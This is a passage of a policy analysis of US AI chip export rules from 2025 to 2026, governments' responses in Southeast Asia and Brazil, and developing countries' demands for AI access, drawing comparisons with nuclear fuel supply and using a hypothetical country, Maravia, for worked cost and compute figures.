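The arrangement was a conditional sale rather than an access bargain, because the Chinese government did not have to promise anything and the seller carried nearly all the obligations. Unlike the Gulf agreements, it had published criteria. The conditions on American supply also put Chinese buyers last in any shortage. Foreign customers of American enrichment plants were in a similar position in 1974, when the plants' capacity sold out.

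China was slow to accept the American offer. Its customs service reportedly stopped clearing H200s, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. China has its own chip industry to protect, and its government had little assurance that the offer would last. At a congressional hearing on 14 January, most members and expert witnesses were sceptical of the new policy. One pending bill would have required 30 days' notice to Congress before each licence.

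### The draft of March 2026

The Commerce Department sent a draft of its promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. The draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The department never published the text, and its reported terms come from a leaked draft. They depended on the size of the order:

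- Small orders would have received only a light review.
- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their government to the United States.
- For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered requiring the buyer's country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* describes the upper two steps but does not specify what would have applied between 100,000 and 200,000 chips. It also reports that the department had been discussing how to turn the approach used in the Saudi and Emirati deals into a formal policy.

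Classifying orders by size would have removed one of the main complaints about the tiers, since Portugal and Spain would presumably have faced the same terms. Governments would also have known roughly what the United States wanted for each quantity. Maravia's planned data centre of 60,000 chips, for example, would have fallen under the second step, so its government would have had to give assurances but not invest abroad.

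A larger project would have been much harder for a country like Maravia. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 200,000 chips would cost $6 billion, excluding buildings and power. If Maravia also had to match its data centre with an equal one in the United States, as the Emirates promised to do, the chips alone would cost $12 billion. The draft offered security guarantees as an alternative to investment, which could have made the top step affordable, depending on what the guarantees involved.

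The draft is weak evidence of American policy, because an official called it preliminary and the department dropped it within three weeks. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. Buyers therefore spent most of 2026 with neither the old limits nor a general replacement.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the next rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect only three days later. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although the bureau normally drafts export rules itself. The Commerce Department was then under pressure over reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb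 China's access to AI chips* (2026).

The new rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule and restores the older licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf states. It also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries, meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to China. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

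Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports the shipment. A separate provision requires a licence for chips going to any data centre, in any country, that supplies more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries.

The bureau also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it listed included import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. A government could therefore lose access for failing to police private companies, even if it had never misused a chip itself.

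All five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Under that rule, Malaysian companies would have had a presumption of approval up to the national limit. The new rule has no national limit, so they may eventually get more chips, but it includes no presumption of approval for any particular number. Most other countries in the former middle tier, such as Poland and India, are better off because they now face neither a limit nor a general licence requirement.

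| Arrangement | Who could get chips | What the United States asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf agreements, 2025 | G42 and Humain, up to 35,000 GB300s each at first | Investment in the United States; security and reporting | Authorisations in November 2025 |
| Export programme, July 2025 | Foreign buyers of packages that American companies propose | Purchase of American systems; compliance with export controls | No general promise of supply |
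| China rule, January 2026 | Buyers in China and Macau, up to the H200's level | Testing, priority for American customers, customer checks; a separate 25% tariff | In effect from 15 January 2026; China discouraged purchases |
| Draft rule, March 2026 | Buyers anywhere, by size of order | Government assurances; for the largest orders, investment or security guarantees | Withdrawn on 13 March 2026 |
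| Interim rule, November 2026 | Companies in five listed countries, by licence | Case-by-case approval; reporting only for US-based companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro then told customers there that Nvidia would not let their orders go out, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The rule required a licence for such sales but did not ban them, yet Nvidia's caution had much the same effect as a ban for the time being.

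### How the five governments responded

None of the five governments rejected the rule outright in its first three weeks. Singapore answered first. In a joint statement, two ministries called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. They also reported talks with American officials on "trusted access" for Singaporean companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Singapore was therefore seeking access for its companies and did not dispute the American right to impose the restriction.

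*Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, as saying that the country did not want to become a hub for sending chips on to China and would examine data centres more closely. The commerce ministry stressed that the measure was not a ban and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports came from the United States, but it wanted clearer criteria and exemptions, the Thai news outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports. That figure understates Thailand's exposure, because the rule also covers American-designed chips made elsewhere. Posttoday (2026), another Thai outlet, reports a finance ministry view that chips might take longer to arrive, but that the conditions could help Thailand put its data centre industry in order.

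Indonesia's minister for communication and digital affairs, Meutya Hafid, acknowledged "short-term uncertainty" for companies building data centres. She promised a single national position, stronger checks against misuse and talks with Washington on how the licences would work. She also urged data centre operators to find out who their customers were and what they used the computing power for (Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026)).

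On 1 December an American official, Jacob Helberg, told reporters that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology, but that the United States looked forward to working with Indonesia, Singapore and others in the region. Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) does not report any test a country could meet to show that it was trusted.

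Brazil's government was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports on 17 November, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Queiroz (2026) writes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* that the licences could affect both a supercomputer the federal government wants to buy and the private data centres it is encouraging through a programme called Redata.

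#### Malaysia's conditions

Malaysia had the most to lose among the Southeast Asian countries with large data centre plans, having attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in the industry since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that operators should comply with the rule, which was due to take effect the next morning (AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). He also said that day that the government would notify 117 approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026)).

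Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line in parliament on 1 December. He accepted what he described as an American condition that US companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States. But he refused any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The summary of the November rule has no such condition. The rule's new licence requirement covers chips entering Malaysia, not chips made there, so Anwar may have been referring to a separate demand in the trade talks.

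Anwar did not expect the American condition to cause trouble, "because we have no other choice" if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He seems to have accepted it out of what Hurd calls self-interest, with little sign that he considered it legitimate. By 6 December he had sent two ministers to ask manufacturers about the effects on tens of thousands of jobs. He was also discussing the condition with Singapore, and hoped that a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case. He stressed the importance of trade with the United States, citing exports worth 100 billion ringgit (about $24 billion), according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

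These mild responses are weak evidence that the governments thought the rule fair. All of them wanted licences or an exemption from the officials they would have been criticising, and most had large exports to the United States to protect.

### Diversion risk and unequal treatment

The American case for export licences is strongest for Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found server racks with no graphics processors, and Malaysia was checking whether chips imported there had left the country again. The United States has blacklisted Megaspeed and other entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A licence gives officials a chance to examine the buyer before the chips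 leave, which is useful if chips sold to one country can end up in another.

Brazil is harder to explain on these grounds. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) argues that the rule groups Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without giving a reason. It suggests that the most likely explanation is a data centre planned at the port of Pecém by TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. If so, the American concern is about one customer, and requiring a licence only for that customer would have addressed it without restricting Brazil's universities and banks.

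The exemption for American companies is the clearest case of unequal treatment. A Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor would need a licence to buy more chips, while an American-owned one on the same street with the same chips and security would not. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) points out that the exemption could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. A Japanese or German operator would face the same disadvantage as the Malaysian one, although the Diffusion Rule had let companies from both countries apply for approval to build almost anywhere.

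American officials can defend part of this difference because they can inspect a company's records and prosecute its managers much more easily at home than abroad. But that argument supports lighter checks for any owner that accepts equivalent inspection, wherever it is based. Under the Diffusion Rule, foreign operators could qualify for lighter checks through audits and security standards, while the November rule's general exclusion covers only American companies.

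A country also has no published way to get off the list. Singapore can prosecute smugglers and Indonesia can make operators check their customers, but the rule's summary does not specify how much of either would persuade the commerce secretary. Nuclear buyers raised the same problem with judgments of intent after the suppliers adopted their non-proliferation principle in 1994.

### Contracts that outlived their terms

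In 2026 the alleged conduct of a few companies led to new conditions for every non-American buyer in five countries. The closest nuclear parallel is Canada's uranium embargo of 1977, which cut off European countries and Japan under conditions that Canada had introduced because of India's nuclear test. A Brazilian hospital group that has never dealt with China is in much the same position as a Japanese utility was in 1977.

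Chip buyers had far less warning than nuclear buyers. Canada announced its conditions about two years before it stopped deliveries, and the American law that interrupted fuel supplies to India's Tarapur reactors allowed a grace period of 18 to 24 months. The November rule took effect three days after its filing, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already on the way, according to Morrison Foerster. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force.

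However, the United States had formally promised India thirty years of fuel, while data centre owners in Malaysia or Thailand mostly had orders with private companies. The owners therefore had less reason than India to expect American policy to stay the same, and weaker grounds for accusing the United States of breaking its word. The losses fall mainly on companies that have put up buildings and contracted for electricity but are still waiting for servers.

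Canada got much of what it wanted from its embargo. Within two weeks, the November rule brought promises of closer checks from Indonesia and Thailand, so it may work the same way. But some of Canada's and America's nuclear customers also concluded that they should find other suppliers or make their own fuel. Anwar insists that Chinese companies remain free to make chips in Malaysia, which would keep a similar option open.

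## Developing countries' demands and proposed bargains for AI access, 2021 to 2026

The governments that faced new chip licences in November 2026 mostly raised their concerns with Washington individually. By then, developing countries had spent five years objecting collectively to technology controls at the United Nations by voting for resolutions that China wrote.

### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

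China submitted the first resolution in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted it with 78 votes in favour. Kristin Huang reported in the South China Morning Post that the United States was among 55 countries that voted against it, and described it as Beijing's first arms control proposal as a UN member. Later versions won 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024, according to a backgrounder from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). The General Assembly recorded 53 votes against the 2024 version and 24 abstentions.

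The UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024) draws on Article IV of the NPT for its central claim, a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The resolution extends this right to "all States" and to peaceful purposes in general, so a country would hold it without having joined a treaty. It adds that nobody should abuse the right to spread weapons.

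In practice the resolution's terms are much weaker. It is not binding, and it urges governments not to maintain restrictions "incompatible with the obligations undertaken". A government that has never undertaken to sell AI chips can comply without changing its export rules. The text does not mention AI, and the treaties it cites deal with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The complaint about export controls is in one paragraph, which notes "undue and increasing restrictions", especially on developing countries, and criticises attempts to impose unilateral measures through "non-proliferation control arrangements", meaning bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Delegates voted on this paragraph separately in committee and kept it by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions, according to the committee's report to the UN General Assembly (2024). The whole resolution won 18 more votes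 a month later, but 20 more countries took part in that vote, so attendance could explain the entire difference. The totals therefore don't show whether some governments wanted the cooperation without the attack on controls.

China also moderated one demand. The 2022 version called for the supplier groups to be "open to participation by all states", while the 2024 version calls only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". In 1995, Iran had made a similar demand for a share in decisions and received a promise of transparency.

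According to SIPRI, support rose from 94 votes to 105 because 15 countries joined the supporters and four left. Brazil was one of the new supporters, although it was the outgoing chair of both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. South Africa, the next chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, has supported every version. Argentina went from abstaining to voting against. India abstained. Its officials did much to popularise the complaint of technology denial, but it now belongs to several of the groups it used to criticise, though not the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

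Many governments see the resolutions as a Chinese attempt to discredit American controls on semiconductors. SIPRI agrees that China had this motive but thinks the votes also reflect wider grievances, perhaps more about national export controls and sanctions than about the supplier groups. Western governments reply that the groups' standards build the confidence that makes trade possible, and that there is no evidence of a measurable effect on development. They cite studies in which countries that adopt export controls also trade more in advanced goods. Those studies are weak support, because a country that already trades in such goods has more reason to adopt controls. According to SIPRI, Western governments also fear that the resolutions could undermine the supplier groups.

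The resolutions have had little visible effect so far. China still takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has obstructed decisions in the export control groups far more than the resolutions have. Many countries that supported the resolutions or abstained have written the groups' control lists into their own law. Like many NPT members, these governments accept the controls in practice but refuse to call them fair.

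China presented a fourth version of the resolution in 2026. After the committee vote at the end of October, China's foreign ministry said the text defended developing countries' lawful right to use technology peacefully (Yicai, *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持*, 2026). The General Assembly adopted the resolution in early December. Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun then linked it directly to AI, saying that rapid progress was widening the gap between rich and poor countries, and condemned a "technological iron curtain" of export controls (万 and 曹, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, 2026).

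### Complaints that no licence would settle

Export controls explain only a small part of why most poor countries have so little computing power. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that just 32 countries, about 16% of all countries, had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations used for AI work. Yet companies in Kenya or Peru have needed no American licence to buy advanced chips, except briefly under the Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced.

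Maravia's planned data centre shows what remains once a government has permission to buy. At the $30,000 a chip assumed earlier, 60,000 H100s cost $1.8 billion before anyone has put up a building. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling:

60,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 84 megawatts

That is about 8% of the output of Maravia's only reactor, and the data centre would need it day and night. Maravia would also need engineers to run the machines and customers able to pay for them. An American licence doesn't provide the electricity, the engineers or the customers. SIPRI similarly describes supply restrictions as one of many factors affecting technology transfers generally, and often a less important one than sanctions.

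Developing countries have made these requests in other UN texts. Governments agree much more readily that poor countries need help than that export controls are to blame. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with support from the United States. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said his country had proposed it because the gap between developed and developing countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*. He also called on the United States to lift its planned curbs on investment in Chinese AI. The resolution avoided that dispute, which probably helped it win American support. A UN General Assembly record shows that a November 2025 committee text on information technology for development passed by 174 votes to two.

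At its Havana summit in September 2023, the Group of 77, which has more than 130 developing countries as members, asked for help with science and technology and rejected technological monopolies that hold back its members. SIPRI reports that members of the group have also complained that bodies such as the IAEA divide their money unevenly between peaceful nuclear uses and security work. In a statement on AI issued at Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, the leaders of BRICS, a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for wider access to AI and for the United Nations to be at the centre of its governance.

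India has concentrated on cost. Its government pooled about 38,000 GPUs from private data centres and subsidised their use, so that researchers and start-ups could rent one for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in a series of international AI summits to be held in a developing country. One working group dealt with "democratizing AI resources", and the final declaration took note of a charter on access to basic AI resources. The charter is voluntary and does not oblige any country to provide chips, money or models. It is weaker than Article IV, under which countries able to help "shall" co-operate.

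The General Assembly has also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all its members, which it scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments were divided over a Russian draft that supported the dialogue and an international scientific panel, and affirmed the UN's role in discussions of AI for development. A committee approved the draft in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making AI and in setting its rules. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies, while the European Union and Canada objected mainly to the procedure.

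Zambia abstained because poor countries had no secured funding to take part in the second dialogue. An invitation is of limited use to a government that cannot pay for delegates and specialist advisers. Zambia had voted for China's resolution on export restrictions in 2024, so it was not indifferent to the larger complaint.

### What the offers contain

Some proposals for AI access are aid and require little or nothing of the recipient. Others would offer access in return for safety rules or alignment with a supplier.

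In September 2024 a UN advisory body on AI proposed a global fund to help local teams train and adapt models. Governments and companies would contribute money or lend computing time, models and data, and recipients would not have to renounce anything in return. At the New Delhi summit the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a target of $3 billion. That would buy 100,000 chips at $30,000 each for the entire developing world, a fifth of the number the United Arab Emirates alone was reportedly to be allowed each year. The money would do more if it subsidised training courses and rented computing, as the IAEA's modest budget does in medicine and farming.

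China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang said China would share its experience and products with other countries, particularly developing ones. The proposal offered members a place in the organization but did not specify how much computing they would receive or how they would qualify for it. A country could accept Chinese help without giving up American chips, unless the US government made it choose between them.

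American offers usually come with conditions. The US programme to export complete AI systems opened a 90-day call for proposals on 1 April 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains that one kind of seller group must permanently offer packages covering everything from chips to applications, while another can form for a single deal and supply only what that deal needs. The second kind gives smaller firms, and perhaps smaller customers, a better chance.

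The same Chinese commentary is hostile to the wider American approach, arguing that a data centre on another country's soil becomes an American "enclave" if US officials can inspect its servers and read its operating logs. Part of this argument rests on conjecture about the draft rule that Washington withdrew in March, but the point about inspectors has some merit. The IAEA, which has developing countries on its Board, inspects civilian nuclear plants in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas the supplier's own officials would inspect the chips.

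American researchers have recommended ways to improve the offer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, proposed keeping country tiers but giving better terms to India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". The Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2025), advised the US government to support useful AI applications abroad to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". This closely resembles the old argument for selling reactor fuel, which was that a country that can buy fuel cheaply should see less need to make it.

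#### Chips for Peace

The most explicit copy of the nuclear bargain came from O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed an agreement among the United States, its allies and most other states willing to keep its terms. It would work as follows:

1. Each member regulates the most advanced AI systems on its territory, under common standards limited to catastrophic risks.
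2. The members that gain most from AI pay for programmes that spread its benefits, especially to members in the developing world.
3. Members use export controls, cybersecurity rules and possibly mechanisms built into chips to keep dangerous systems from outsiders.
4. An international organisation sets the standards, and its experts and the other members check compliance.
5. A member that breaks the rules risks expulsion and the loss of advanced chips and software.

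O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal uses chips mainly as a threat, whereas Eisenhower's speech offered nuclear technology as a benefit. O'Keefe compares control over chips to control over highly enriched uranium. The possible benefits he lists are cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved capacity for running them, training and other help building local capacity, and cash. He thinks recipients should be "in the driver's seat" in choosing among these and should help to shape the agreement from the start, which would answer the complaint about exporter clubs. But he does not specify the amounts, and he acknowledges that some in the developing world think programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short and that China may offer aid with fewer conditions.

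*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, sorts the benefits a country could receive into three kinds: the resources for making AI, access to finished systems, and a share of the money those systems earn. A government that wants technological independence gets little of it from access or money.

#### When a leader would share

Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) uses a formal model to ask when a country that leads in a dangerous technology would share knowledge with a country behind it, in return for the second country staying out of the race. The central problem can be seen with invented numbers. Suppose the lagging government values winning at 100, expects a 10% chance of winning and would have to spend 5 to compete:

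Value of racing = 0.10 × 100 − 5 = 5

An offer of access worth 8 would persuade it to stay out. But suppose the knowledge it receives raises its chance of winning to 20%:

Value of racing after receiving the knowledge = 0.20 × 100 − 5 = 15

The government will now break the agreement unless it would lose benefits worth more than 15. Sharing is therefore safest when the shared knowledge helps little with the dangerous work, or when the leader can withhold future benefits that the other country values highly. The Tarapur fuel contract met neither condition, because each American delivery added to the plutonium that India could threaten to extract, and France could replace the American supply.

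The same reasoning is discouraging for poor countries. A country with almost no chance of building the most advanced AI would give up almost nothing by promising not to, so a supplier worried only about a race has little reason to offer it anything in return. The supplier would reserve its best offers for countries that could compete or help a competitor. This fits the difference between what the Emirates obtained and what Jordan could expect, although Emirati money is the more obvious explanation. A poor country's best argument for a share may be justice, or its vote in the General Assembly, but neither would get it many chips.

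### Fuel without the plant

Letting a country use a finished AI model that it cannot make itself is the closest equivalent to supplying reactor fuel without an enrichment plant. The recipient gets the product, while the supplier keeps the chips that made it. A government can also obtain more of the production chain by renting computing power, buying chips or acquiring chipmaking machines.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | Who can cut it off, and how fast | Closest nuclear equivalent |
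|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, used over the internet | Use the model, and adapt it within the provider's limits | The provider or its government, at once | Electricity from a foreign power station |
| Downloaded model weights | Run and alter the model on any suitable chips | Nobody, once downloaded; new versions may stop | A stock of fuel already delivered |
| Rented computing | Run models and train new ones | The cloud company or its government, at once | A share in Eurodif |
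| Owned chips | The same, on its own premises | The supplier can stop replacements; installed chips last for years | Centrifuges sold on "black box" terms |
| Chip-making equipment | Make chips, given the skills and materials | The maker, by withholding parts and service over months | The know-how for making centrifuges |

Access to a hosted AI model is much less secure than a supply of reactor fuel. A nuclear power station that has just refuelled can run for a year or more without new deliveries, which gives it time to find another supplier. If a country's hospitals use an American model to read X-rays and the provider closes their account during a dispute over fishing rights, they lose the service the same day. They may be able to switch to a competitor, but doctors would first have to test whether the new model reads their images just as well.

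Downloaded weights give better protection against being cut off. The hospitals could keep a copy of an open model and run it on a few dozen of their own chips, and no foreign government could take it back. Unlike uranium fuel, weights are not used up, so a store of them would never need refilling, though it would become dated. An international agency could therefore run an AI version of a fuel bank, holding tested models and spare computing capacity in several countries for hospitals, schools and public services whose provider had cut them off for political reasons. The hard part would be agreeing on who decides which interruptions qualify, which the IAEA's Board also argued over.

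Such a reserve would not help a government that wants to build its own models. In 1968 Egypt's delegate feared a market in which poor countries sold raw material and bought back the finished product. A country that supplies data and subscribes to foreign AI is in a comparable position. Local engineers also cannot learn much about making models from a subscription, just as Iran learned nothing about centrifuges from Eurodif.

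#### Quantity in place of a physical barrier

The nuclear analogy is weakest for chips. The same chips can run a hospital's model or train a dangerous one, with no technical barrier like uranium enrichment between the two uses, so suppliers have to rely mostly on limiting the quantity they supply.

The Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models whose training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Suppose an H100 averages 40% of its peak speed during training:

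One chip = 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^14 operations a second

60,000 chips: 10^26 ÷ (60,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 7 weeks

1,700 chips: 10^26 ÷ (1,700 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 147 million seconds, or 4.7 years

Maravia's national data centre could thus train such a model in less than a year, while a university limited to the rule's yearly small-order allowance would need most of five years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A limit on chips therefore provides part of the barrier that enrichment provides for nuclear fuel, while still letting hospitals, banks and universities obtain chips.

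But the limit on chips does not reliably limit what a country can do with AI. Better training methods reduce the number of operations a given ability requires, so a safe number of chips this year may be too many in three years. Owners can also pool their chips or rent more abroad. A country that downloads a capable open model starts with most of the training already done, just as a centrifuge operator who starts with reactor fuel has 71% of the enrichment work for a bomb already done.

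Chip-making equipment is a closer match for enrichment technology, since few countries have it and it is extremely hard to copy. O'Keefe noted in 2024 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, was the only producer of the lithography machines needed to make them. Most developing countries are as far from having this equipment as Indonesia was from having a centrifuge plant in 1968. They would therefore give up little by buying chips without the machines, but they would give up much more if the chips themselves were limited, because ordinary businesses and public services want them too. O'Keefe acknowledges a related weakness in his own analogy, which is that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

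### Whether sharing spreads the danger

Any access programme might also spread the dangers that the controls are meant to contain. O'Keefe gives the example of biological weapons. He judged that the models of 2024 were of little use to an attacker, but thought it reasonable to worry that later ones might help more, for example with troubleshooting. He also warns that a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Fuhrmann's finding that civilian nuclear aid often preceded weapons programmes gives the worry some support, although Miller's results suggest that ordinary dependence on foreign suppliers did more to restrain countries than to encourage them to seek weapons.

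One reply is to share AI in a form the supplier can monitor and withdraw. A provider of a hosted model can refuse dangerous requests and close an abuser's account, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can try to remove the safeguards. Hosted access for Maravia's hospitals would add little to the danger if the same model is already on sale to a billion people elsewhere. This is a good argument for subsidised subscriptions, but not for giving away the weights of the most capable models.

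Another reply is that refusing access has its own risks. The Carnegie Endowment warned that too much control would cut American companies off from large markets and slow AI development. Countries denied American chips could also turn to China, where suppliers may ask for fewer safeguards, as Brazil turned to West Germany in 1975. The strength of this argument depends on how good the alternative is. ISRO took two decades to replace a rocket engine, while the builders of India's PARAM computer took three years.

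*Chips for Peace* would require recipients to regulate dangerous AI at home and accept checks, so advocates of sharing can also argue that a well-run programme could lead to more oversight than a sale without conditions. This depends on the checks working, and O'Keefe concedes that nobody knows whether they can at a cost governments would accept. Nuclear inspectors took decades to develop their methods, and nuclear material is much harder to copy than a file.

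Suppliers and recipients disagree most over suppliers' power to cut off access. O'Keefe wants benefits that are "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". Every feature that makes them robust, such as a chip's ability to report its location or shut down outside an approved site, also gives a foreign government more control over the recipient's hospitals and banks. Fudan University notes that bills introduced in Congress in May 2025 would require controlled chips to verify their location. Suppliers will see this requirement as the AI equivalent of safeguards, while governments that remember Tarapur will regard it as another way to interrupt a contract.

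Goodman calls debates over abstract rights of access to nuclear technology "both bitter and pointless" and recommends practical projects instead. For AI, this is sound advice on skills, electricity and the price of computing, where a grant can help even without agreement on principles. It does not help with the question of who controls the switch. An international agency could hold the switch and use it only under published criteria, as the IAEA does with the uranium in Kazakhstan, but the United States would then have to give the agency a decision that its November rule leaves to the commerce secretary.
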